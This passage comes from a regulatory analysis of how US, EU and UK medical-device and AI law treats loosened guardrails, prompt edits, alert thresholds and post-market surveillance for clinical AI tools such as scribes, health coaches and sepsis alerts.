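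Errors are harder to distinguish from intended outputs when a company knows about them and keeps them. TORTUS AI suggests that tolerating an output because it is clinically useful may extend a product's purpose in the same way as designing it. For example, a scribe might sometimes add a plausible diagnosis that nobody mentioned. If the manufacturer could remove these diagnoses with a checking step but leaves it off because doctors like them, it has chosen to provide what began as errors.

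A switch that the hospital controls falls between these cases. If a hospital turns off the checking step to get notes faster, the scribe makes more errors, but the manufacturer's stated purpose stays the same. If the manufacturer labels the switch "allow clinical suggestions," it has offered a second function, which weakens its claim to sell only a documentation tool.

### Numan's health coach

Numan, a British digital health provider, asked the Airlock a related question about a product outside device regulation. Its AI coach, Nu, chats with adults in a weight-loss program about diet, exercise and motivation. Some of them take anti-obesity drugs. Numan considers Nu a wellbeing product because it does not diagnose, plan treatment or monitor a disease.

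At an MHRA workshop, participants considered four versions of Nu:

| Version | What Nu uses | Participants' view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No clinical or structured personal data | Easier to treat as wellbeing support |
| 2 | Diet, sleep, activity and weight | Personalization alone does not settle the matter |
| 3 | Blood test results that a clinician has reviewed | Much closer to a medical purpose |
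| 4 | Blood results plus a memory of the person's history | Closer still, and possibly a form of monitoring |

Participants discussed the difference between telling someone their iron is low and telling them they have iron deficiency. Even the first statement becomes more medical if Nu then suggests supplements. Participants did not agree on where explanation becomes diagnosis, but they broadly agreed that a disclaimer would not settle the question if the product encouraged people to rely on its interpretation.

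Judgments also changed with how Numan presented the product. Participants gave weight to wording and disclaimers when they discussed intended purpose in general terms, but cared more about what each product did when they looked at specific ones. MHRA concluded that features that pose little risk individually can combine into a product with a different function, so a manufacturer should periodically review them together.

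This matters for guardrails because the foundation model behind a coach like Nu can probably already explain a blood test. Turning the second version into the third might require only adding a data connection and removing a filter. With older software, a developer would need months to build the same feature and would know it was adding one.

The workshop was a discussion of hypothetical products. A technical fault prevented Numan from demonstrating its prototype, and nobody assessed whether the coach's answers were safe. Participants also ran out of time for a question about Aegis, a separate model that classifies Nu's messages after Nu sends them. Numan wanted to know whether building Aegis into Nu, so that it acted in real time, would change the regulatory position. If so, companies would have a reason to keep a useful guardrail out of their products.

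### The US exclusion for decision support

US law has its own boundary. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Clinical decision support qualifies if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process or analyze medical images or certain signals, such as those from a diagnostic test.
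2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional or makes recommendations to one.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely primarily on it.

FDA updated its guidance on the exclusion in January 2026. The agency considers whether software supports a professional's judgment or replaces and directs it, and whether the professional can review the basis for a recommendation, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter. The sepsis alerts described earlier do not meet these criteria.

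Whether a generative tool qualifies for the exclusion can depend on its prompt. For example, a hospital might have an assistant that answers doctors' questions about antibiotics, with a system prompt that tells it to list the reasonable options, quote the guideline behind each one and refuse questions from patients. This assistant plausibly qualifies. Then the hospital deletes the instruction to quote guidelines because doctors find the answers too long. A doctor now reads "give ceftriaxone" with nothing to check it against, so the assistant may no longer meet the fourth condition. If the hospital also opens the assistant to patients, it fails the third condition too, since the exclusion covers only software for professionals.

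It is unclear who would have to act. Device status depends mainly on the intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product, so the hospital's edit would not automatically turn the manufacturer's assistant into a device. The answer changes if the manufacturer invites such edits or advertises the patient version. FDA's remanufacturing rules help little because they cover changes to a finished device, and the assistant was not a device before the edit. FDA also never reviewed the assistant, so there is no reviewed range for the edit to fall outside. A loosened guardrail can therefore be harder to catch on an excluded tool than on a cleared device.

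Even the original prompt protects less than it seems to. A language model can quote a genuine guideline that does not support its answer, and a busy doctor may see the quotation without reading it. The condition works best when the quotation is short and the decision can wait.

### FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions. On its page for the paper, FDA states that the document is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in policy and sets no expectations for future submissions. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to adopt the ideas. The paper covers only functions that are already devices, and the law firm Covington (2026) points out that the paper does not help developers decide whether a particular generative function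 is a device.

FDA suggests placing each function on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels: giving non-directive information, directing action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The other axis is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe.

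Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces some of FDA's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk. Advising a patient with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

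Loosening a safety setting can move a function across this grid without changing the model. If the hypothetical sepsis alert used a generative model, turning off the confirmation step would move it from supervised to autonomous action. A scribe that started adding treatment plans to its notes would move from information toward directing action.

FDA treats the first of these boundaries as a continuum. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an output can direct action without words such as "recommend" or "should," and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. A conversation can also start with general information and end with instructions. A guardrail that only bans certain words would therefore do little to keep a tool in a lower-risk position, which is consistent with what participants in the Numan workshop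 thought about disclaimers.

### Testing the device as configured

The most important idea for safety settings is that FDA would evaluate the final device "as configured and intended to be deployed," not the foundation model alone. The evaluation would include the system prompt, the filters and the checking steps. The TORTUS results support this approach, since the share of drifting notes differed by roughly a factor of two depending on whether The Shell was on.

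The phrase is less clear when customers can change the configuration. A manufacturer might test its scribe with the default template and sell it to hospitals that write hundreds of their own, so the results would apply to a version of the device that few hospitals use. To avoid this, the manufacturer could test the most permissive setting it offers, test a sample of customers' templates, or lock the instructions that matter most.

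FDA's proposed evaluation starts with benchmarking, or running the device through many standard test cases. One of ten elements is scope maintenance, which testers would check by trying to push the device outside its purpose with hostile prompts, emotional manipulation, long conversations, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the model reads. Refusing too many legitimate requests would also count as a failure.

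That second kind of failure gives guardrails the same trade-off as alert thresholds. Suppose one request in 1,000 is out of scope, and a filter stops 90% of those but wrongly blocks 2% of ordinary requests. Among 10,000 requests, it would stop nine of the ten out-of-scope requests and block about 200 legitimate ones. Staff would see about 22 mistaken refusals for each correct one and would soon, reasonably, ask for a looser filter. A manufacturer that tested only with hostile prompts would not anticipate this problem.

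After benchmarking, FDA would want clinical confirmation under realistic conditions. The options include past patient data, shadow deployment, trained actors playing patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. The TORTUS example shows why both stages are useful. A benchmark full of hostile prompts would have shown the Context Guardrail working well, but in the shadow tests it made no measurable difference to routine notes. A company that ran only the benchmark might overestimate the safety of ordinary use. If it ran only the shadow tests, it might remove the guardrail and lose the protection against hostile prompts.

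FDA also suggests that the grader of the outputs, even if it is a language model, should be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the model's developer. The TORTUS study would not meet that standard, because the manufacturer wrote the rubric and ran the grader.

Lenz objects that FDA does not explain how a manufacturer should set the design requirements that determine its pass marks. TORTUS AI faced this problem too. It measured drift carefully but did not propose a drift rate at which the scribe should change class, and the workshop did not agree on where documentation ends and decision-making begins.

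### When a prompt, guardrail or supplier's model changes

FDA would use premarket test results as a baseline. A manufacturer that changes the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or a guardrail could then repeat the tests and compare the results. Arnold & Porter reports that the agency is considering a range of controls, from a record in the manufacturer's quality system to FDA authorization before the change. A predetermined change control plan could cover some changes, as NHS England's plan for Safe Summarisation is meant to. However, Hall Render notes that changes to generative devices may be hard to specify fully in advance.

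A single rule for all prompt edits would not work well. Correcting a spelling mistake and deleting "do not suggest treatment" both change only a few words, but the deletion removes a restriction. Repeating the tests is a reasonable way to tell these edits apart, provided that the tests cover the behavior the deleted words were preventing. If no test case involves treatment advice, both edits would get the same score.

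According to Arnold & Porter, the paper lists three sources of change: the manufacturer's own updates, a model that continues to evolve, and updates by the supplier of the foundation model. The list does not include a hospital's edits to a prompt or template. On this account, the paper extends change control to suppliers but not clearly to deployers, whose settings are still left to the original evaluation and later monitoring.

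A foundation model has safeguards of its own, and Hall Render notes that the model can determine which requests a device refuses and what content it allows. A supplier's update could therefore loosen a medical device's guardrails overnight without the manufacturer or the hospital doing anything. The 510(k) rule on changes is written for a seller that decides to change its device and then distributes the new version. It fits poorly when a supplier makes the change and the seller learns of it afterward.

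FDA asks how manufacturers should detect such changes. Innolitics, which sells engineering and regulatory services to companies building these devices, advises them to negotiate fixed model versions and advance notice of updates. In 2024, it also proposed rerunning a standard test every night. Fixing the version protects better while it lasts, but suppliers retire old models, so a manufacturer would still need the test when it has to switch models.

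FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary master file for foundation models. A supplier would give FDA confidential information about its model, and a device manufacturer could, with the supplier's permission, refer to the file in its submission. The file might cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its guardrails, and the supplier's commitments about updates. The file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its finished device was safe and effective.

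For safety settings, the commitments about updates would be the most valuable part, because a description of today's guardrails helps a reviewer only until they change. The scheme's weakness is that suppliers have little reason to take part, as FDA acknowledges. Medicine is a small part of the market for a general-purpose model, and a supplier that promises not to change its safeguards gives up some freedom to improve them for its other customers.

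### Disagreements in the public comments

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Business groups and health care providers disagreed with parts of the proposal for different reasons.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the grid to decide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes using it as a new classification system. The Chamber, whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a device on each axis. It also fears that sharp boundaries would let a small difference in description lead to much heavier requirements, and that companies would design devices to fit a category instead of to reduce risk. That fear is realistic for guardrails, because a company could add a weak filter to move its device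 into a category with lighter requirements, then let customers turn the filter off.

FDA is considering whether tools for patients carry more risk, because patients may be less able to spot a wrong answer. The Chamber replies that the agency should not presume this and should look at how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. This is a better guide to risk than the type of user alone, but it makes the rating depend on a review that a hospital might be able to remove. A manufacturer that wanted a lower rating because of this review would have to show that it stays in place.

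The Chamber also argues that safeguards alone should not determine whether a function is a device. This is right for a filter that only makes a device safer, since a diagnostic tool with such a filter is still a diagnostic tool. The argument is less convincing when the guardrail defines what the tool does. Without the instruction to quote guidelines, the antibiotic assistant performs a different function, so a regulator could hardly judge the assistant without looking at the prompt.

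The Chamber rejects the term "competency," which FDA borrowed from clinical training and licensing, because a general claim of competence could suggest humanlike ability. It prefers that devices be tested on specific tasks under the intended conditions of use. The two approaches may differ little in practice, since FDA would also choose tests based on the device's intended use. But task-specific results would make it easier to see which tasks depend on a particular guardrail.

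Responsibility is the more serious dispute. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. Their case is strong for the model, the filters and the default prompt, because a hospital usually cannot inspect any of them. It is weaker for a template or prompt that the hospital wrote itself, because the manufacturer may never have seen the text and cannot test it unless the hospital shares it.

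## How do European and British rules treat a loosened setting?

American law places the duty to seek a new clearance mainly on the company that sells the device. European law can place a similar duty on a hospital, even if the hospital never sells or shares the altered device. England already requires hospitals to assess the clinical risk of changing their software.

### Device changes in the European Union

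The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied since May 2021. Under the MDR, the manufacturer of any device above the lowest risk class hires a notified body, an independent organization designated by a member state to assess devices. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the EU. No central EU agency reviews ordinary devices the way FDA does.

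A device's class determines how closely a notified body examines its settings screen. The notified body assesses the technical documentation of every class III device. For most class IIb devices it assesses one representative product from each generic group, and for class IIa devices one from each broader category. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if the decisions it informs could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to class III if they could cause death. Under that wording, a sepsis alert could be class III. If the manufacturer successfully argued for class IIb, the notified body might sample a different product and never see which thresholds the alert accepts.

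The MDR uses the phrase "significant change" for older devices that companies may still sell under the previous rules, though people in the industry often use it for any change that needs approval. A manufacturer that significantly changes the design or intended purpose of such an older device loses this transitional permission. If the notified body has individually assessed a device's documentation under the MDR, Annex IX requires the manufacturer to get the body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions prescribed for its use. For other devices, the manufacturer's contract with the notified body has to cover which changes the manufacturer must report.

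The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national authorities, has published guidance on significant changes to the older devices. One example it gives of a significant change is replacing required user input with a closed-loop algorithm, which acts on its own output. Removing the confirmation step from the hypothetical sepsis alert would be this kind of change.

### Article 16: taking on the manufacturer's duties

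Article 16 of the MDR applies to distributors, importers and any "other natural or legal person," which is broad enough to include a hospital. Such a person takes on the manufacturer's obligations by doing any of three things:

- selling the device under their own name, unless an agreement keeps the original manufacturer responsible
- changing the intended purpose of a device already on the market or in service
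- modifying such a device in a way that may affect its compliance with the regulation

The obligations include technical documentation, a quality management system, post-market surveillance and, for most software, a certificate from a notified body. Few hospitals could meet these requirements for a product they bought.

The word "may" means that nobody has to show that the modification made the device unsafe. Article 16 can also apply to a hospital that doesn't distribute the modified device, because it covers devices "put into service." There is an exception for someone who adapts a device for an individual patient without changing its intended purpose. That exception would fit a clinician who adjusts a setting at the bedside much better than an administrator who changes one for a whole hospital.

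It is harder to say when a hospital has changed the intended purpose. The MDR defines intended purpose by the manufacturer's labeling, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. A doctor who consults an adult sepsis score for one 15-year-old has not changed any of these. A hospital that lowers the minimum age to 12 and writes a pediatric protocol around the alert has arguably given the device a new purpose, but it could reply that only the manufacturer's statements count. The EU has no counterpart to the American statute that protects practitioners' use of marketed devices, because it leaves the organization of medical care to the member states. A hospital's freedom to use a device off-label therefore depends partly on national law.

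### The AI Act's test for a modified system

The EU AI Act adds a second set of rules. Under the Act, the company responsible for an AI system is the "provider", normally the manufacturer in the case of a medical device. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" if the device needs assessment by a notified body.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system, after it goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider had assessed. Those requirements include accuracy, human oversight and risk management.

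Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, whether someone intends to distribute the modified system further or the current deployer keeps using it. The American rule on 510(k) devices has no such wording.

Article 43(4) also exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. This exemption doesn't cover a sepsis model whose parameters stay fixed, but its manufacturer can rely on the definition in Article 3(23), which leaves out planned changes. At least under the AI Act, a plan to unlock thresholds up to 80 at hospitals that pass a local test could therefore work in the EU too.

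*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) interprets these provisions as a test of identity, which determines when an AI system is still the same regulated system. This comes close to addressing loosened settings, but the test depends on what the manufacturer foresaw, and a manufacturer can foresee a setting without testing it. If the documentation describes thresholds from 0 to 100, a hospital that picks 80 can say that the manufacturer foresaw the change.

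The Act's accuracy rules weaken this argument somewhat, because providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. In the earlier example with 10,000 patients, sensitivity was 90% at the lower threshold and 75% at the higher one. If the instructions declare only the 90%, the declaration is wrong for every hospital that uses the higher threshold. A manufacturer could avoid the problem by declaring accuracy across the whole range, but would first have to measure it.

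### When a deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act resembles Article 16 of the MDR. A deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, or if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. A hospital that rewrote a general-purpose chatbot's prompt to have the chatbot diagnose patients could fall under that last rule.

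The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it generally has to cooperate with the new provider and supply the necessary information and technical access. This partly answers the objection that hospitals lack the design records they would need for a submission. However, an original provider that clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one does not have to hand over its documentation.

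Under Article 26, a hospital that stays a deployer must take measures to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger patients, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

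The most important duty for safety settings is to follow the manufacturer's instructions. If the manual for the sepsis alert requires hospitals to keep confirmation on, a hospital that turns it off breaches Article 26, whether or not the change counts as a modification. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, although each member state decides how far to fine public bodies. But a manufacturer can write instructions that allow looser settings, and a hospital that follows them complies with this duty.

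### The dates, and two unfinished reforms

None of these high-risk duties yet applies to a hospital using a sepsis alert that is a medical device. The AI Act originally applied them to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (May 2026) says that the extra time will help manufacturers, but that some may be disappointed to remain subject to both the AI Act and device law. The law firm expects the reform of device law to add AI requirements to the MDR or to its implementing acts and guidance.

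The Commission proposed that reform on December 16, 2025. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that commentators have concentrated on a few of its features, including looser classification for some devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification. Dropping recertification would save manufacturers money, but it would also remove a regular occasion for a notified body to question the range of settings a device allows.

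The proposal also appears to provide for planned changes, through change control plans that manufacturers agree with their notified bodies. It would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, where the high-risk requirements and the duties in Articles 25 and 26 do not apply directly. If lawmakers accept that move without adding equivalent duties to the MDR, the clearest European obligation on hospitals to keep a safeguard on will disappear, possibly before it takes effect.

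The reform is not yet law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has kept most of the Commission's text and made some changes. National health ministers have agreed on a common position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*. On November 25, 2026, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* reported that Parliament would vote in December. Parliament and the ministers still have to agree on a single text.

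### The four cases in Europe and England

The table shows how these rules apply to the four cases of the sepsis alert. The EU column assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties have taken effect in their present form. The England column covers only the hospital's duties under the clinical safety standard DCB0160.

| Case | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised from 60 to 68, within the reviewed range | Nobody returns to FDA | Nobody needs a new assessment. The hospital follows the instructions and monitors the alert | The hospital assesses the risk first |
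| Supplied switch used to turn off confirmation | Not the hospital. The manufacturer probably must file if its 510(k) left out the switch | The hospital is in breach if the instructions say to keep confirmation on. It might become the provider if the manufacturer never assessed the switch | The hospital assesses the risk first |
| Manufacturer's update allows thresholds up to 90 | The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) | The manufacturer probably needs its notified body's approval, unless it planned the change | The hospital assesses the update before using it |
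| Hospital's own script accepts every order | Unsettled | The hospital probably takes on the manufacturer's duties | The hospital assesses the risk first |

Europe and the United States differ most over the script that presses "accept". An American hospital can argue that it distributes nothing, but in Europe that argument fails under both Article 16 and Article 43(4). A hospital could still claim that the script leaves the device itself unmodified. That claim is weak under the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, because the script removes a doctor's chance to stop an order before the software places it.

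A better defense is the MDR's exemption for devices that a health institution makes and uses only in-house. The hospital would have to meet the relevant safety requirements, work under a suitable quality system, and justify why no equivalent device on the market could meet its patients' needs. The last condition would be hard to meet, because the unaltered alert is on the market. If the exemption applied, the altered alert would not need a notified body's assessment and might also fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category.

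The case of the supplied switch is less clear. If the manufacturer described the switch in its documentation and the notified body accepted it, turning it off is a foreseen use of the device, and the hospital no more needs a new assessment than it would in the United States. If the documentation left the switch out, neither the manufacturer's assessment nor its plans covered automatic ordering, and a regulator could treat the hospital's choice as a substantial modification. That would be harsh on a hospital that only used the product it bought. It would make more sense for the regulator to pursue the manufacturer, which added the switch without assessing it.

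Even the ordinary move from 60 to 68 can mislead a doctor who has learned how the alert behaves at 60. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a related problem, update opacity, in which users cannot tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. The possible causes they list include changes to thresholds and oversight workflows, and they argue that the AI Act is too coarse to handle changes that stay within what the provider assessed. Telling users about every change would overload them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose notifying each group of users only when a change is large enough to affect how far they should rely on the system. Their framework is theoretical, but a hospital could easily apply the idea by telling ward staff whenever the threshold moves by more than, say, five points.

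### Britain's draft rules on change plans

Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and its Approved Bodies do the work of the EU's notified bodies. Northern Ireland follows the EU's rules. Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*, a law firm's summary, explains that software changes currently trigger an assessment of whether the change is significant and require recertification by an Approved Body.

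On May 8, 2026, MHRA (2026) published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, which would introduce predetermined change control plans for software. Changes within a plan's scope would not need full recertification. An Approved Body would first have to approve the plan, according to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations*.

That condition leaves out products with no Approved Body, including the lowest-risk devices, which manufacturers certify themselves. NHS England, for example, would have no legal duty to follow the plan for its summarization tool. The plan would still be useful for these products, even though their manufacturers have no recertification to avoid, because it makes a company set pass marks before it tests a change.

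The draft would also have less effect on devices approved abroad. DAC Beachcroft, another law firm, notes that the draft would recognize EU CE marks indefinitely, and that more than 90% of devices reach the British market that way. A manufacturer that relied on a CE mark would presumably still seek approval for changes from its European notified body. The draft would open a faster route for devices already approved in Australia, Canada or the United States. If the sepsis alert entered Britain on the basis of its American clearance, it would keep its untested thresholds unless someone in Britain asked about them.

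The regulations are still a draft. Their proposed adoption date is December 2026, and DAC Beachcroft expects them to enter into force in June 2027, with a transition period of three years for general devices and five years for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.

### England's clinical safety standards

England has a separate pair of standards for health IT, issued under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that deploy and use their products. Unlike the voluntary IEC 80001 family, these standards bind organizations that provide NHS care.

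Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates and controls the risks, and records them in a hazard log. It then writes a clinical safety case report arguing that the product is acceptably safe, and makes the report available to customers. Under DCB0160, the hospital does the same for its own setting, taking account of its staff, workflow and configuration of the product. When the hospital modifies the deployed system, it has to repeat the risk process for the change.

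The second hospital in the sepsis example, which turns off confirmation at night, shows how this could work. At the lower threshold, the alert led to 98 unneeded antibiotic courses per 10,000 patients with confirmation on and 980 with it off. If a third of alerts come at night, the hospital would have two-thirds of 98 plus one-third of 980, or about 392 unneeded courses per 10,000 patients. At one life-threatening allergic reaction per 1,000 unneeded courses, about one in 25,500 patients would have such a reaction, roughly twice the manufacturer's earlier limit of one in 50,000. The safety officer would have good grounds to refuse the change, or to require a pharmacist's check at night instead.

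To do this calculation, the officer needs the manufacturer's assumption that doctors reject nine in ten false alarms, which should appear in the safety case report. The English system suits loosened settings better than American or EU device law because it makes the organization that changes the setting responsible for assessing the risk and gives it a way to get the information it needs. It also avoids the argument over whether a setting is part of the device, since the hospital has to assess the risk either way.

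The standards cover health IT in general, including some products that device law does not cover. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, MHRA has confirmed that ambient voice tools are not medical devices under the current rules if they are intended solely to transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician's review. A hospital that gives such a tool a riskier note template must still consider the clinical risk under DCB0160.

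The weakness of DCB0160 is that the hospital approves its own safety case, and no regulator reviews it before the hospital changes a setting. An administrator who doesn't realize that a threshold is a clinical matter may never tell the safety officer about a change. The standards also don't apply in Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland.

### The National Commission's recommendations

MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. The Commission (2026) published its recommendations on September 10. The government accepted all 44 on October 6, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance does not change the law, and the draft regulations date from four months before the Commission's report.

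Its most relevant recommendation is that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out both parties' risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden after deployment. A contract for the sepsis alert could name the thresholds the manufacturer has tested, require confirmation to stay on, and oblige the hospital to report any change to either setting. This would close the information gap left by the lifecycle standards, but it would work less well for a small hospital that signs whatever standard terms the vendor offers.

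The Commission also wants MHRA to provide clear ways to manage and authorize changes in advance, because it considers the current framework poorly suited to models that need frequent updates. In March, its members had agreed on the need to consider how monitoring could become part of change control plans, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026). HTN reports that the Commission was concerned about the many AI products that manufacturers themselves place in the lowest risk class, and thought some might need more oversight than registration. Moving those products into a higher class would also make the draft's provisions on change plans apply to them.

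Another recommendation is staged authorization, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on British learner drivers' cars. A new model would start under close supervision and tight guardrails, and receive fuller authorization if it performed well in real use. A regulator could apply the same approach to settings. The sepsis alert might begin with a fixed threshold and mandatory confirmation, and hospitals would be allowed to change the threshold once the manufacturer had results from several sites.

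Removing confirmation would face more resistance. The Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, found in workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York that participants regarded human oversight as a critical condition for using AI in care. The group was small, but the Commission also found, in a consultation of more than 12,000 people, that public support depended on meaningful human oversight.

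Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI safely at scale. The Commission proposes a toolbox to help hospitals assess their readiness, and a shared repository where they can see how others control risks. A small hospital could use the repository to learn which thresholds similar hospitals had tested, though it would need someone qualified to judge whether those results applied to its own patients.

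## Can post-market surveillance detect a loosened setting?

In addition to reviewing devices before sale, regulators require manufacturers, and to a lesser extent hospitals, to report harm that devices may have caused. If a hospital quietly raises the threshold on its sepsis alert, these reports may be the only way outsiders could find out. But the reports would probably not reveal the change, because they cover injuries and malfunctions, and software that follows a hospital's settings has not obviously malfunctioned.

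### Reports and recalls in the United States

Under 21 CFR 803, a manufacturer must tell FDA, usually within 30 days, when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. The manufacturer has only five working days to report if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths to FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions. FDA publishes the reports it receives in a database called MAUDE.

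Suppose a patient at the hospital with a threshold of 80 reaches a score of 74, triggers no alert and dies of sepsis. No one will report the death unless someone suspects the software, which did nothing the staff could notice.

A hospital that traced harm to a loosened setting might well have to file a report, because the regulation covers harm from user error and from inadequate design or labeling. The regulation also counts a failure to meet the labeling's claims as a malfunction. If the labeling gives a sensitivity of 90% and the alert now catches only 75% of cases, a hospital could call that a malfunction. But nobody can measure sensitivity from one patient, and the manufacturer could reply that the 90% applied to a different threshold.

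Even a careful reporter might leave out the threshold. FDA's reporting form has fields for the device's brand, model, serial number and operator, but none for its settings, so the reporter would have to think to mention them in the written description.

In a recall, a company corrects or removes a device that violates FDA's rules. Companies usually do this voluntarily, and for software the correction is often an update. The sepsis alert's manufacturer could recall it because the settings screen accepts thresholds up to 100, but the company would first need to learn that this was causing harm.

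### Surveillance plans in the European Union and Great Britain

European law requires manufacturers to look for problems as well as report them. Under the Medical Device Regulation, every manufacturer needs a surveillance plan that explains how it will collect and assess complaints, incidents and published evidence. The plan must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing the device's benefits and risks. For devices above the lowest class, the manufacturer must also write a periodic safety report, at least once a year for classes IIb and III and every two years for class IIa. Great Britain has required similar plans since June 16, 2025.

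The periodic report must include sales figures and an estimate of how many people use the device, which helps put the number of incidents in context. The manufacturer must also report a significant rise in non-serious incidents. This reporting could reveal a problem with settings if the manufacturer chose to record the settings at each hospital, but the rules do not require it to.

The EU AI Act comes closer because it requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and changing a threshold could be such an event. This requirement does not yet apply to medical devices, and the proposed reform of European device law may remove it.

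The reports are also hard to combine. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a search of several regulators' databases for incidents involving AI devices. The researchers had to adapt their search to each database and screen records by hand, partly because the naming system for devices has no codes for AI. The level of detail varied between countries and between reports.

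### What the reports and recalls contain

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the American reports. The researchers linked 823 AI devices with 510(k) clearance to 943 reports filed from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are unsafe, because their makers may report more diligently and nobody knows how often people use each device.

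About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Only two described deaths, and both indicated that the device was not responsible. One injury report concerned a false negative from heart-imaging software, which the company traced to an analyst's mistake. The database does not track how often such human errors occur.

None of the 943 public reports gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, so an outside researcher could not match them to a hospital's settings even if the hospital had recorded every change. FDA may hold details that it does not publish.

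Babic and colleagues point out that some failures appear only across many patients. Suppose a tool gives 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The tool is badly wrong about the group, but no single prediction is clearly a malfunction. A loosened threshold is similarly hard to detect from a single missed case, because every alert system misses some. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may also ignore it rather than file a report.

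They propose that manufacturers send FDA a quarterly update whenever the conditions in which hospitals use a device have changed substantially. They are thinking of changes in patients and data, but the update could easily include settings. However, a manufacturer can only report a change it knows about.

Recalls are more informative about the device itself. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall records in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) in 182 recall events. Of these events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. After adjustment for company type, clearance date and specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled.

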